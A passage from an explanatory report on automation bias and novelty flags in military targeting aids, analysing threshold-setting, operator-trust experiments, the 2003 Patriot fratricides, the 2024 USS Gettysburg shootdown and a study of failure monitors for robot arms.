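where both probabilities take the "unknown" reply into account. With equal costs, the right-hand side is 0.1 when half the people are friends and 1.9 when 95% are. The soldier in the first case should shoot unless the target looks strongly like a friend, and the soldier in the second only if the target looks more like an enemy. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy, the two values rise to 1 and 19. The researchers compared the bias that participants showed with the ideal one, which told them whether participants were leaning on the reply too much or too little.

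In the first experiment that Bryant summarises, participants found it hard to estimate how reliable the system was. Those who trusted it more relied on it more, but trust did not closely follow its accuracy. Some people could therefore rely too much on a poor system and others too little on a good one. When the researchers told participants how reliable the system was, their trust and reliance became appropriate.

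This finding seems to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but the two may concern different kinds of instruction. A soldier can judge how far to adjust from a figure for how often "unknown" means "enemy", but not from a general warning to be careful. The figure also takes no extra attention to use, and Parasuraman and Manzey attribute much of the bias to lack of attention.

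In another experiment, participants were better at telling enemies from friends when a graphic faded as the device's reliability fell. They also relied on the device more appropriately when its reliability and identification appeared in one display than when the two were shown separately.

Giving operators a similar figure for novelty flags would be harder, because the share of flagged objects with a wrong label changes with the weather, the sensor and the enemy's equipment. An "unknown" reply is also evidence that the target is hostile, since enemies do not carry the transponder, but a novelty flag is not. A soldier used to treating "unknown" as a sign of danger could make a fatal mistake by treating "unfamiliar" the same way.

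Expectations can make that mistake more likely. In one experiment, 28 Canadian reservists each patrolled a simulated village and met 48 figures in four blocks. When the briefing before a block described a general threat, the reservists reported more hostile contacts and mistook friends or neutrals for enemies slightly more often, though the second effect was marginal. A novelty flag worded like a threat warning might have a similar effect.

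Bryant also describes an experiment in which participants shot more friends when friends sometimes had a conspicuous feature that participants associated with enemies. The same thing can happen with real allies, who may carry equipment that a soldier has never seen.

An imperfect aid can still be useful despite these problems. Bryant and Smith (2011) tested 24 participants and found that people with a rifle-mounted friend-or-foe aid shot fewer friends than people with no aid. A test of a combat identification system on the US M16A2 rifle found no practical increase in average reaction time, so this kind of query may take much less time than the 15-second check in the running example.

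People who know an aid's weaknesses may not always correct for them. In Motherboard's *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*, the Canadian researcher Justin Hollands described work on software that detects targets automatically. People who knew the software's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. This looks like a mistake, because someone who knows that software marks too many things as targets should be more sceptical of its marks. Hollands also found that people detected targets much better with the software than without it, whichever way it was biased.

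### False marks and unchanged trust

The trust people report in an aid, which researchers often measure, can be a poor guide to how its errors affect them. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, tested 83 students and 57 online workers. They searched grassland scenes for tanks and clicked on each one they found. Icons like those a soldier might see in an augmented reality headset marked the supposed tanks. One group's icons sometimes appeared above houses, and the other group's icons were sometimes missing from tanks. The share of correct cases ranged from 25 to 100%.

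| | Icons sometimes on houses | Icons sometimes missing from tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks that people missed | More than without icons, even with a fairly reliable system | No more than without icons |
| Time spent searching as errors increased | Fell | Rose |
| Mental effort that people reported | Lower | Higher |
| Trust in the system | Similar | Similar |

People with false icons were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people with missing icons, even though every tank in the false-icon scenes was marked. They were also twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. Clicking on a marked house is an error of commission. The group with missing icons could have made many errors of omission by overlooking unmarked tanks, but they searched for longer and found them.

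As the system got worse, people became more likely to click on houses with icons and less likely to click on tanks with icons, so the false icons did not produce a simple cry wolf effect. Monfort and colleagues suggest that the clutter overwhelmed people, who then stopped searching carefully. Soldiers have more reason to persist, but the researchers expect that hours of careful searching would exhaust them.

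The design may exaggerate how much more often the false-icon group missed tanks, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. At the lowest reliability, that group had nine tanks among 27 marked houses, whereas the other group had 36 tanks, nine of them with icons. The effect of distance is a more robust warning for military use. False icons did more harm at longer distances, and an operator is least able to correct a wrong mark on a vehicle that is a few pixels wide.

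A mine-hunting experiment also found that false alarms did not change how much people trusted the aid. Fifty psychology students looked for mines in 340 sonar images of the seabed. For each image, they gave a first answer, then saw advice from a recognition aid and a supposed human teammate before giving a final answer. One version of the aid raised a false alarm in 25% of trials and missed a mine in 5.6%. The other had these rates reversed, so both made the same number of errors.

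Trust in the aid fell over the session by about the same amount in both groups. But students whose aid raised few false alarms became more confident in themselves and trusted the teammate more than the other students did, although this difference in trust was only just statistically significant. Perhaps they sometimes found a mine that the aid had missed and took credit for it.

The students got no feedback on the images during the main test, so they could not be sure which alarms were false. They also knew that the aid looked for objects with mine-like features, which could have made a false alarm seem reasonable. Users of novelty flags are in a similar position, since a flag on an odd-looking truck also seems reasonable. The students who ignored alarms in the plant simulation, by contrast, knew how accurate those alarms were.

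In another experiment, 22 operators of unmanned aircraft used a target identification system with either high or low reliability. The researchers tried to create a difference in trust between the groups but failed. A unit that surveys its operators and finds steady trust in a novelty detector should therefore also measure how many true flags those operators check and how many wrong labels they accept.

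### Soldiers with a display of uncertainty

One possible remedy for automation bias is to show the operator how uncertain the software is. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested this in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, using virtual reality with 36 active-duty US soldiers and analysing data from 29 of them. A simulated soldier walked towards the participant from 50 or 75 metres away. The participant had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether the soldier was a friend or an enemy, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian.

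The researchers blended the friendly and enemy patterns, so some targets had a pure pattern and others were close to an even mix. In one block of trials, the participant saw only a box around the target. In the other two, the box also had a threat estimate, shown as a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. Eight filled dots meant an estimated 75 to 85% chance of an enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second. It fluctuated more when it was less certain, and became steadier and more accurate as the target came closer.

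These displays changed the kind of errors soldiers made. The researchers had also expected them to make soldiers more accurate, but found little evidence that the overall error rate changed. The table gives the estimated error rates for targets with a pure camouflage pattern.

| Starting distance and display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friend" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 metres, box only | 10% | 34% |
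| 50 metres, box and dots | 5% | 28% |
| 75 metres, box only | 18% | 38% |
| 75 metres, box and dots | 33% | 37% |

With only the box, the soldiers were cautious about calling anyone an enemy, so their "enemy" answers were wrong less often than their "friend" answers. Gardony and colleagues think this caution came from military training to avoid friendly fire. With the dots or the bar, the soldiers remained cautious about near targets but not distant ones. The researchers conclude that soldiers trusted their own eyes when they could see well and the estimate when they could not.

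If the soldiers did rely on the estimate more when the target was far away, they relied on it most when it was least accurate. They took 3.3 seconds on average to answer, enough time for a person walking briskly to cover about five metres, so they often answered while the target was still distant and the estimate was still fluctuating. The evidence that they relied on it more at a distance is limited, because the uncertainty ranges around the 18% and 33% figures overlap (6 to 34% and 20 to 47%). A programming error also delayed the distant targets by about a second, so the researchers could not analyse response times.

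The soldiers never saw a notice that a target was unfamiliar to the software. They could still read an answer from seven filled dots out of ten, even when the dots flickered, but a novelty flag would not have given them one. A direct test of novelty flags would show people the same wrong labels with and without a flag and count how often they changed their decision. It would also have to flag some correct labels, because a flag that made people abandon right and wrong labels equally often would slow them down without helping them find the errors.

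### Experience with AI

Susceptibility to automation bias may depend on a person's experience with AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a survey experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI decision aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Over-reliance appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability.

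Over-reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's overconfidence, and whether the aid was described as highly competent. A developer's sales pitch could therefore increase over-reliance before an operator has used the product.

The pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make operators more prone to over-reliance. But the experiment did not follow anyone through training. It compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, and probably in other ways too. The respondents were also members of the public, and no lives depended on their decisions. The results are still compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that experts show automation bias, because a pilot or image analyst can be an expert at the job and know little about how the software fails.

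### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that falsely stated a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) explains that an analyst had misidentified the cargo in a report prepared with the help of AI, and that American forces were getting ready to intercept the ship. The account comes from four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN.

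Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that military aircraft were already in the air before anyone discovered the mistake, and calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. The evidence is too limited to support that description because, as Keating also notes, CNN's account does not explain how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. The analyst may have accepted a machine's answer despite contrary evidence, which would be an error of commission. But the AI could also have accurately summarised a bad source, or the analyst could have misread a correct answer.

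The incident is better evidence of how far an unchecked error can travel. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data come from. A novelty flag can be lost in a similar way. If the first operator dismisses it and passes on only the label "tank", the commander who approves the strike cannot know that the software marked the vehicle as unfamiliar.

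## What the Patriot and USS Gettysburg shootdowns show

Someone caught the mistake about the Chinese ship before American forces boarded it. No one caught the mistakes in time during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system twice fired at friendly aircraft after a computer had reported incoming missiles. Three airmen died. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter that its screens had shown as "unknown". None of these crews had a novelty detector, but like operators responding to a novelty flag, they had to decide how far to trust a machine's label with little time to check it.

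### Patriot's two modes

Patriot's radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its computer classifies each track. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where a computer can much more easily mistake one object for another. Hawley calls the logic brittle, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. Automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence a decision.

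When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through every step of an engagement. Hawley mentions reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no crew hit one, and the Army came to trust the mode more than Hawley thinks it should have.

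### The Tornado

In 2003, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but they had no role against aircraft. A friendly aircraft was therefore in danger mainly if the system misidentified it as one of these two kinds of missile.

The first such error came on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Tornado was returning from Iraq and descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but got no reply.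 The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they had to cover the many types in use around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. One of the criteria was the lack of an IFF reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check it.

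The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The inquiry also found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than Iraq's weapons or identifying false alarms. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) similarly list false targets as a gap in Patriot simulator training. According to the inquiry, if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

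### The launchers on standby

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. Hawley believes they wanted a "second look" before the system could fire. The system stayed in automatic mode, so the computer could still prepare an engagement at full speed, but it could not fire while the launchers were on standby.

| Mode | Launchers | What happens when the computer identifies a missile to engage |
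|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Ready | The system waits for an operator to authorise the engagement |
| Automatic | Ready | The system fires unless an operator stops it |
| Automatic | Standby | The system cannot fire until the crew brings a launcher to ready |

This put a person between the computer's classification and the launch, but that person controlled whether the launchers were ready, not whether to fire at a particular track. Once they made a launcher ready, the system could fire at any target the computer had already chosen, even if no one had looked at that target again.

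On 2 April, the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only for the batteries to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the director either did not know about the mode or forgot it in the rush.

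The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the missile's expected position. There was no missile, so the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The director apparently expected the order to prepare the launchers without firing, as it would have in semi-automatic mode.

US Central Command gave a different account of the false track. It found that a Patriot battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The battery told its headquarters, which then designated the jet's path as a missile track. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that a second battery made the same mistake. If the batteries shared data or suffered the same interference, their agreement was only weak evidence that the aircraft was a missile.

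The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission can take longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows, so Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the missile defence a substantial success. It judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

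Nine of the 11 decisions to fire were correct, which is a PPV of 82% if each decision is treated as an alert. That is about five times the PPV of the running example, and a unit would welcome a novelty detector that accurate. Yet Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls the 18% share of friendly aircraft unacceptable. The acceptable share is lower for firing decisions because acting on a false missile identification can kill people, while acting on a false novelty flag usually takes an operator 15 seconds.

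Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) in the 30 days of the campaign. That is more than 4,500 for each of the nine missiles, which the Defense Science Board rounds to 4,000 to one. The table shows what different error rates would mean if the system recognised all nine missiles.

| Friendly flights that the system takes for missiles | False missiles | Real missiles | Share of reported missiles that are real |
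|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 82% |

A system that classified 99.9% of friendly flights correctly would still report more than four false missiles for every real one. The last row matches the two shootdowns, although according to Hawley the false track on 2 April did not come from an aircraft.

Several radars could also watch the same flight. With about 60 Patriot fire units in the region, the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. At two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce two errors on average. Such a rate is almost impossible to verify beforehand, because testers would need about three million independent observations without an error to be 95% confident that errors are rarer than one in a million.

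Counting only the two shootdowns also understates the number of false tracks. In a passage quoted by the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, said that the system created false ballistic missiles and that operators wondered whether the targets on their screens were real. The PPV of the computer's missile reports was therefore probably lower than 82%, but no public count of the false tracks exists. The operators' doubts could have been the start of a cry wolf effect. Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, so there is no sign that these doubts made anyone hold fire against a real one.

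### Where the investigations place the blame

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to explain how the shootdowns had become almost inevitable. Hawley answered that operational tests many years earlier had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training and procedures never covered it. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

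Patriot crews trained through rote drills. Personnel policy put inexperienced soldiers in key posts, and crews learned from the prevailing culture to react quickly and trust the system without question. Hawley concludes that these conditions led to automation bias, but warns against blaming the operators too much, because they did what the Army had taught them.

The first problem the Defense Science Board lists is the encrypted IFF system, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war. The second is weak links between air defence systems, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". The third is trust in automation. The Army ran Patriot largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more control and fixing IFF, but cautioned that there was often too little data to establish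 the exact causes.

The British inquiry found faults on both sides. Its contributory factors include the American classification criteria, rules of engagement and training, as well as the Tornado's IFF, the route planning and misleading instructions to aircrew. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder. Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and the British inquiry agreed that they had followed their rules. The two sides differ mainly on how much weight to give the transponder. Either a working transponder or narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile would have prevented the shootdown.

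Officials judged the F/A-18 shootdown more harshly. NBC News reports that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, though the public summary gave no details. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and accused the board of hindsight bias, because the board relied on evidence that was much easier to interpret afterwards.

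Without the classified reports, it is hard to tell whether the breach of procedure mattered. Hawley is also not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992. But later events support the institutional explanation, since replacing two careless crews should have solved the problem if they had been its main cause. The Army changed Patriot's software and procedures, added cases like those of 2003 to its training and taught soldiers to question the computer's classification. Yet in a major test of new software in 2006, Hawley's team saw fratricides and the conditions that lead to them far too often. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

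### Would a novelty flag have helped?

Patriot never gave its crews novelty flags, and their main error was acting on false tracks rather than ignoring warnings. The shootdowns were therefore closer to errors of commission, and they aren't evidence of a cry wolf effect. They also don't show whether crews would have grown tired of novelty flags, or how the Army would have reacted if they had.

A flag could still have helped the Tornado. The British inquiry estimated that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, so a 15-second radio call to the neighbouring battery would have used a quarter of that time. Even if the battery hadn't answered, the delay might have given the system enough time to reclassify the aircraft. The alert burden would not have been heavy if the system had flagged only tracks it had already classified as missiles.

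However, a detector probably would not have flagged the Tornado. The aircraft was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to its base, much as other coalition aircraft did every day. If the reference set included friendly aircraft, a detector like the one Rainey and colleagues tested would probably have found many similar flights. Without a flag, the Patriot crew might have trusted the missile label even more. To catch the wrong label, the detector would have had to compare the track only with known anti-radiation missiles.

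The crew may also have had too little time to assess a flag. Hawley says they had less than 10 seconds to decide in the Tornado case, while the inquiry says they had a minute. The two figures may start from different moments, but neither source explains its figure. In 10 seconds, the crew could have done little more than follow a rule set in advance, such as holding fire on flagged tracks. That rule would be dangerous if the track were a real anti-radiation missile, because the missile would be heading for the crew's own radar.

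The rule could also have let ballistic missiles through. The Defense Science Board notes that Iraq's missiles in 2003 were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. A detector trained on the earlier war might have flagged all nine as novel, and each flag would have been correct. A crew that held fire because of those flags would have failed at Patriot's main job of stopping ballistic missiles.

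A novelty detector would probably have had a better chance of flagging the false track in the F/A-18 case, since a track created by interference may well differ from that of a real missile. But a flag alone would not have saved the aircraft, because the tactical director already did not intend to fire. A flag might even have encouraged the order to get ready, which is a sensible precaution while taking another look at a doubtful track. To save the F/A-18, the software would have had to block automatic launches against flagged tracks, with the same risk of stopping a launch against a real missile.

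A flag that only appeared on the screen would probably not have prevented either shootdown. It would have had a better chance with the Tornado, if the detector had recognised the poor match and the crew really did have a minute. The crew would also have had to believe the flag over a missile label they had been trained to trust.

### The "unknown" jets over the Red Sea

Patriot's computer gave its crews a specific but wrong label, while the crew of USS Gettysburg had a vaguer label and settled on a specific identification themselves.

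In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. Houthi forces in Yemen had just answered American air strikes with missiles and drones. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. Gettysburg also fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets as they came in to land. It shot down one, whose crew ejected and survived, and the missile fired at the other passed just behind it. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the ship also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

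The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times reports that Link 16, the datalink through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, had been failing for weeks. On the evening of the shootdown it was down for about three hours but came back more than two hours before the ship fired. The IFF system had also failed repeatedly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on intermittent faults that left old IFF data on the display or prevented replies from being matched with tracks. The sailors on duty did not know IFF was not working.

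Other sources of information were also poor. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes a change of shift in Gettysburg's combat information centre as the jets were returning. The cruiser had reduced radar coverage because a helicopter was landing on it, and the radar on an early warning aircraft overhead had malfunctioned. The Super Hornets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles.

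### How "unknown" came to mean "missile"

The label meant only that the ship had not identified the jets. To conclude that a jet was a missile, the crew had to rely on other beliefs, at least two of which were false. They thought that IFF and Link 16 were working, in which case a friendly jet should have identified itself. According to Air Force Times, observers on the ship also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

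A simple calculation shows how much these beliefs matter. Suppose that ten friendly aircraft and one missile are in the air, and that the missile always appears as "unknown". If identification fails for one friendly aircraft in 100, an average of 0.1 friendly aircraft will also appear as unknown, so about 91% of unknown tracks will be missiles. If it fails for half the friendly aircraft, an average of five will appear as unknown, and the figure drops to about 17%. If the crew think that no friendly aircraft are flying, they will take every unknown track for a missile.

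The crew could therefore have misread the "unknown" label without being careless. If the equipment had been working and the sky had been empty, treating an unknown track as a threat could have been right. The crew needed a warning that the identification system itself had failed, like the flag that marks a broken instrument in an airliner. That warning would have changed the meaning of every "unknown" on the screen, which another "unknown" label could not do.

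The threat also mattered, because a ship under attack must destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly", as Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this kind, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Patriot's computer had applied a similar rule to the Tornado when it counted a missing IFF reply as evidence that the aircraft was a missile. The rule makes sense because a cruise missile does not answer IFF either, and a ship that waits for certainty may be hit. But when the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft fails, the rule can lead a crew to shoot one down.

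Eyer wrote before the investigation came out and relied partly on unnamed sources, who said that the ship's computer sometimes delayed IFF replies, datalink positions and electronic warfare reports, and that nobody had warned the crew. Eyer adds that the missile system will not fire at a target that has given a valid encrypted IFF reply. If so, a lost reply could remove both the friendly label and the block on firing. Navy officials later confirmed a software problem with IFF across the fleet, and told reporters, including TWZ's, that the Navy had spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis, the combat system that connects the ship's sensors and weapons.

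The faults do not fully explain the shootdown, because there was evidence that the jets were friendly. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have identified them. According to Task & Purpose, investigators found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not speak up forcefully enough. The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but added that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. In the Tornado case, by contrast, the battery was largely cut off from the wider air picture.

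As with Patriot, who gets blamed depends on which causes are listed. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor joint training and a lack of forceful backup and cohesion, but not the IFF or datalink faults. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, so the training problem was real. But better teamwork would still have had to overcome a display that showed friendly aircraft incorrectly.

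The comparison with novelty flags is imperfect. A Super Hornet was one of the most familiar aircraft the crew could meet, and it became "unknown" because an identification did not get through, not because it looked unfamiliar. But with either label, the operator has to work out why the system did not recognise something. The cause could be a new weapon, a friendly aircraft with a fault, or a problem with the operator's own sensor. On a night of missile attacks, a crew may assume it is a new weapon, just as an analyst in winter may assume that snow caused the flag.

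## Why thresholds get loosened

If snow sets off flags all winter, the quickest way to stop the complaints is to loosen the threshold. The unit then gets fewer false and nuisance flags but misses more novelties. This is often a good trade. However, the people making it see the flags they are removing and seldom see the novelties they will miss, so they can easily loosen the threshold too much.

### When a flag is worth raising

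Signal detection theory gives a rule for setting the threshold. The likelihood ratio of a novelty score is the number of times more common that score is among novel inputs than among familiar ones. If p is the share of inputs that are novel, a flag is worth raising only when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false flag / cost of a miss).

The earlier rule for a soldier deciding whether to shoot has the same form, with enemies replacing novel inputs and friends replacing familiar ones.

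In the running example, 1% of objects are novel, so (1 − p) / p is 99. The table shows the best threshold for that detector at three costs, again assuming the scores follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Harm done by one miss | Likelihood ratio needed for a flag | Detection rate | False flags an hour | Missed novelties an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times that of a false flag | 1 | 95% | 99 | 1 |
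| 10 times | 9.9 | 83% | 19 | 3.4 |
| Equal | 99 | 60% | 2.3 | 8 |

The running example's threshold is therefore the best one only if missing a novel object is about 99 times as bad as a false flag. If a miss is only ten times as bad, loosening the threshold is a clear gain, because it removes 80 false flags an hour and adds between two and three misses. The rarity of novel objects matters as much as how bad a miss is. If they were a tenth as common and a miss was still ten times as bad as a false flag, the best threshold would be the one in the last row.

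This rule is stricter than the earlier comparison, in which checking flags with a PPV of 16% was worthwhile if a miss was more than about five times as bad as a wasted check. That comparison covered all the flags together, including those on very odd objects. An object whose score is exactly at the running example's threshold has only a 1% chance of being novel, the same as an object picked at random. Checking all the flags can therefore be worthwhile overall, even though the weakest ones waste the operator's time.

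Nuisance flags, which mark novel objects that the classifier labels correctly anyway, strengthen the case for loosening the threshold. If the classifier gets half of the novel objects right, missing those does no harm, so the average miss does half as much harm as it would if the classifier got them all wrong.

### An operator who ignores half the flags

The rule assumes that the operator checks every flag. Suppose a detector catches 95% of novel objects, but the operator has seen so many false alarms that he or she checks only half of all flags. Together they catch 95% × 50% = 47.5% of novel objects. Developers then loosen the threshold, which cuts the detector's catch rate to 80%, and the operator starts checking 90% of flags. Together they now catch 80% × 90% = 72%.

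In the running example, that is 14.4 novel objects an hour instead of 9.5. Under the bell-curve assumption, total flags would fall from 118 an hour to about 30, and checking them all would take less than eight minutes instead of 29.5. An operator who had lacked time might well check nearly all of them, but one who distrusted the detector might take much longer to start doing so.

The gain depends on how much compliance rises. If the detector flags 80% of novel objects, the operator has to check more than 59% of true flags to do better than before. If compliance stays at 50%, the detector and operator together catch only 40% of novel objects, fewer than before the threshold was loosened.

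The benefit of loosening also depends on which flags the operator skips. The airport screeners described earlier acted on true alarms more often than on false ones. If the operator in this example checked half of all flags but three-quarters of the true ones, the original detector and operator would already catch 71% of novel objects, and loosening the threshold would gain almost nothing. A unit therefore needs to know how often its operators check true flags, which is harder to measure than how often they check flags overall.

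### How many false alarms a robot can afford

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates when alarms do more harm than good, using simulated robot arms controlled by AI models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A monitor watches each attempt at a task and raises an alarm if the attempt seems to be failing. The robot then stops, resets and tries again. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves time, but stopping one that would have succeeded wastes a reset and requires a new attempt.

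The savings and the waste cancel out when the false alarm rate is

f* = (p / (1 − p)) × d × S / W.

Here p is the share of attempts that fail and d is the share of failures the monitor catches. S is the saving from each caught failure, which is the cost per time step multiplied by the number of steps left when the alarm sounds. W, the cost of a false alarm, is the cost of the reset plus the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start, minus the cost of the steps the interrupted attempt would still have taken. The researchers measured all costs in resets and assumed that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth of a reset.

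One monitor raised an alarm when the robot's gripper had hardly moved for some time. With an AI model called OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7% of attempts failed, and the monitor caught 87.9% of the failures. It caught them so late that each catch saved only about 0.09 resets, while each false alarm cost about 1.24. The break-even false alarm rate was therefore

f* = (0.137 / 0.863) × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1%.

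The researchers set this monitor's threshold to flag 5% of successful attempts, but it flagged 7.25% of new ones. With a second AI model, π0.5, it flagged 7.04%, while the break-even rate was only 0.45%. Even an ideal monitor that caught every failure at the first step would break even at a false alarm rate of 2.8 to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 to 2.4% with π0.5.

Rearranging the formula shows that a monitor is worth having only if d/f is greater than ((1 − p) / p) × (W / S), where f is its false alarm rate. This condition is closely related to the likelihood ratio rule, but it uses a ratio for the whole monitor instead of the likelihood ratio of a single score.

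Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tried choosing each threshold to minimise cost instead of aiming for 5% false alarms. With these costs, the best policy was usually to switch the monitor off. In five of eight combinations of monitor and response, the chosen threshold produced no alarms in the final test, and none of the other three reliably reduced cost.

This problem barely showed in the monitors' detection scores. Measures of accuracy and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but a monitor did not reliably cost less than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. The monitors did better on harder versions of the tasks, where failures were more common. In one test where 34% of attempts failed, a monitor reduced the cost of each completed task by about 0.04 resets. When the robot responded to alarms with a short recovery movement instead of a reset, the extra cost of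 having a monitor fell by a factor of between 3 and 13, though the monitors still did not reliably reduce the overall cost in the main tests.

### What would change in a weapon system

Most of these numbers would be different for a targeting aid. Every failure in the robot study was an attempt that ran out of time, so missing one only wasted time. With a targeting aid, a missed novelty could lead to an irreversible strike on a bus. A false flag usually wastes less time than in the robot study, because it requires a 15-second check rather than a reset and a new attempt, but in air defence a 15-second delay could mean losing the ship.

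Both differences usually favour a more sensitive detector, but novel objects may be much rarer than the robots' failures, which favours a less sensitive one. The robots also obeyed every alarm, whereas an operator may ignore many.

Loosening a threshold can make sense even when a miss would be disastrous, because operators have limited time to check flags. At 15 seconds a check, an operator with no other work can check at most 240 flags an hour. When there are more flags than that, every false flag the operator checks takes time away from another that may be true. The formula ignores this limit and treats the thousandth false flag in an hour as no worse than the first. If a missed novelty is 100 times as bad as a false flag, the formula gives a break-even false alarm rate of 96% in the running example, which absurdly implies that a detector that flagged nearly everything would still be better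 than none.

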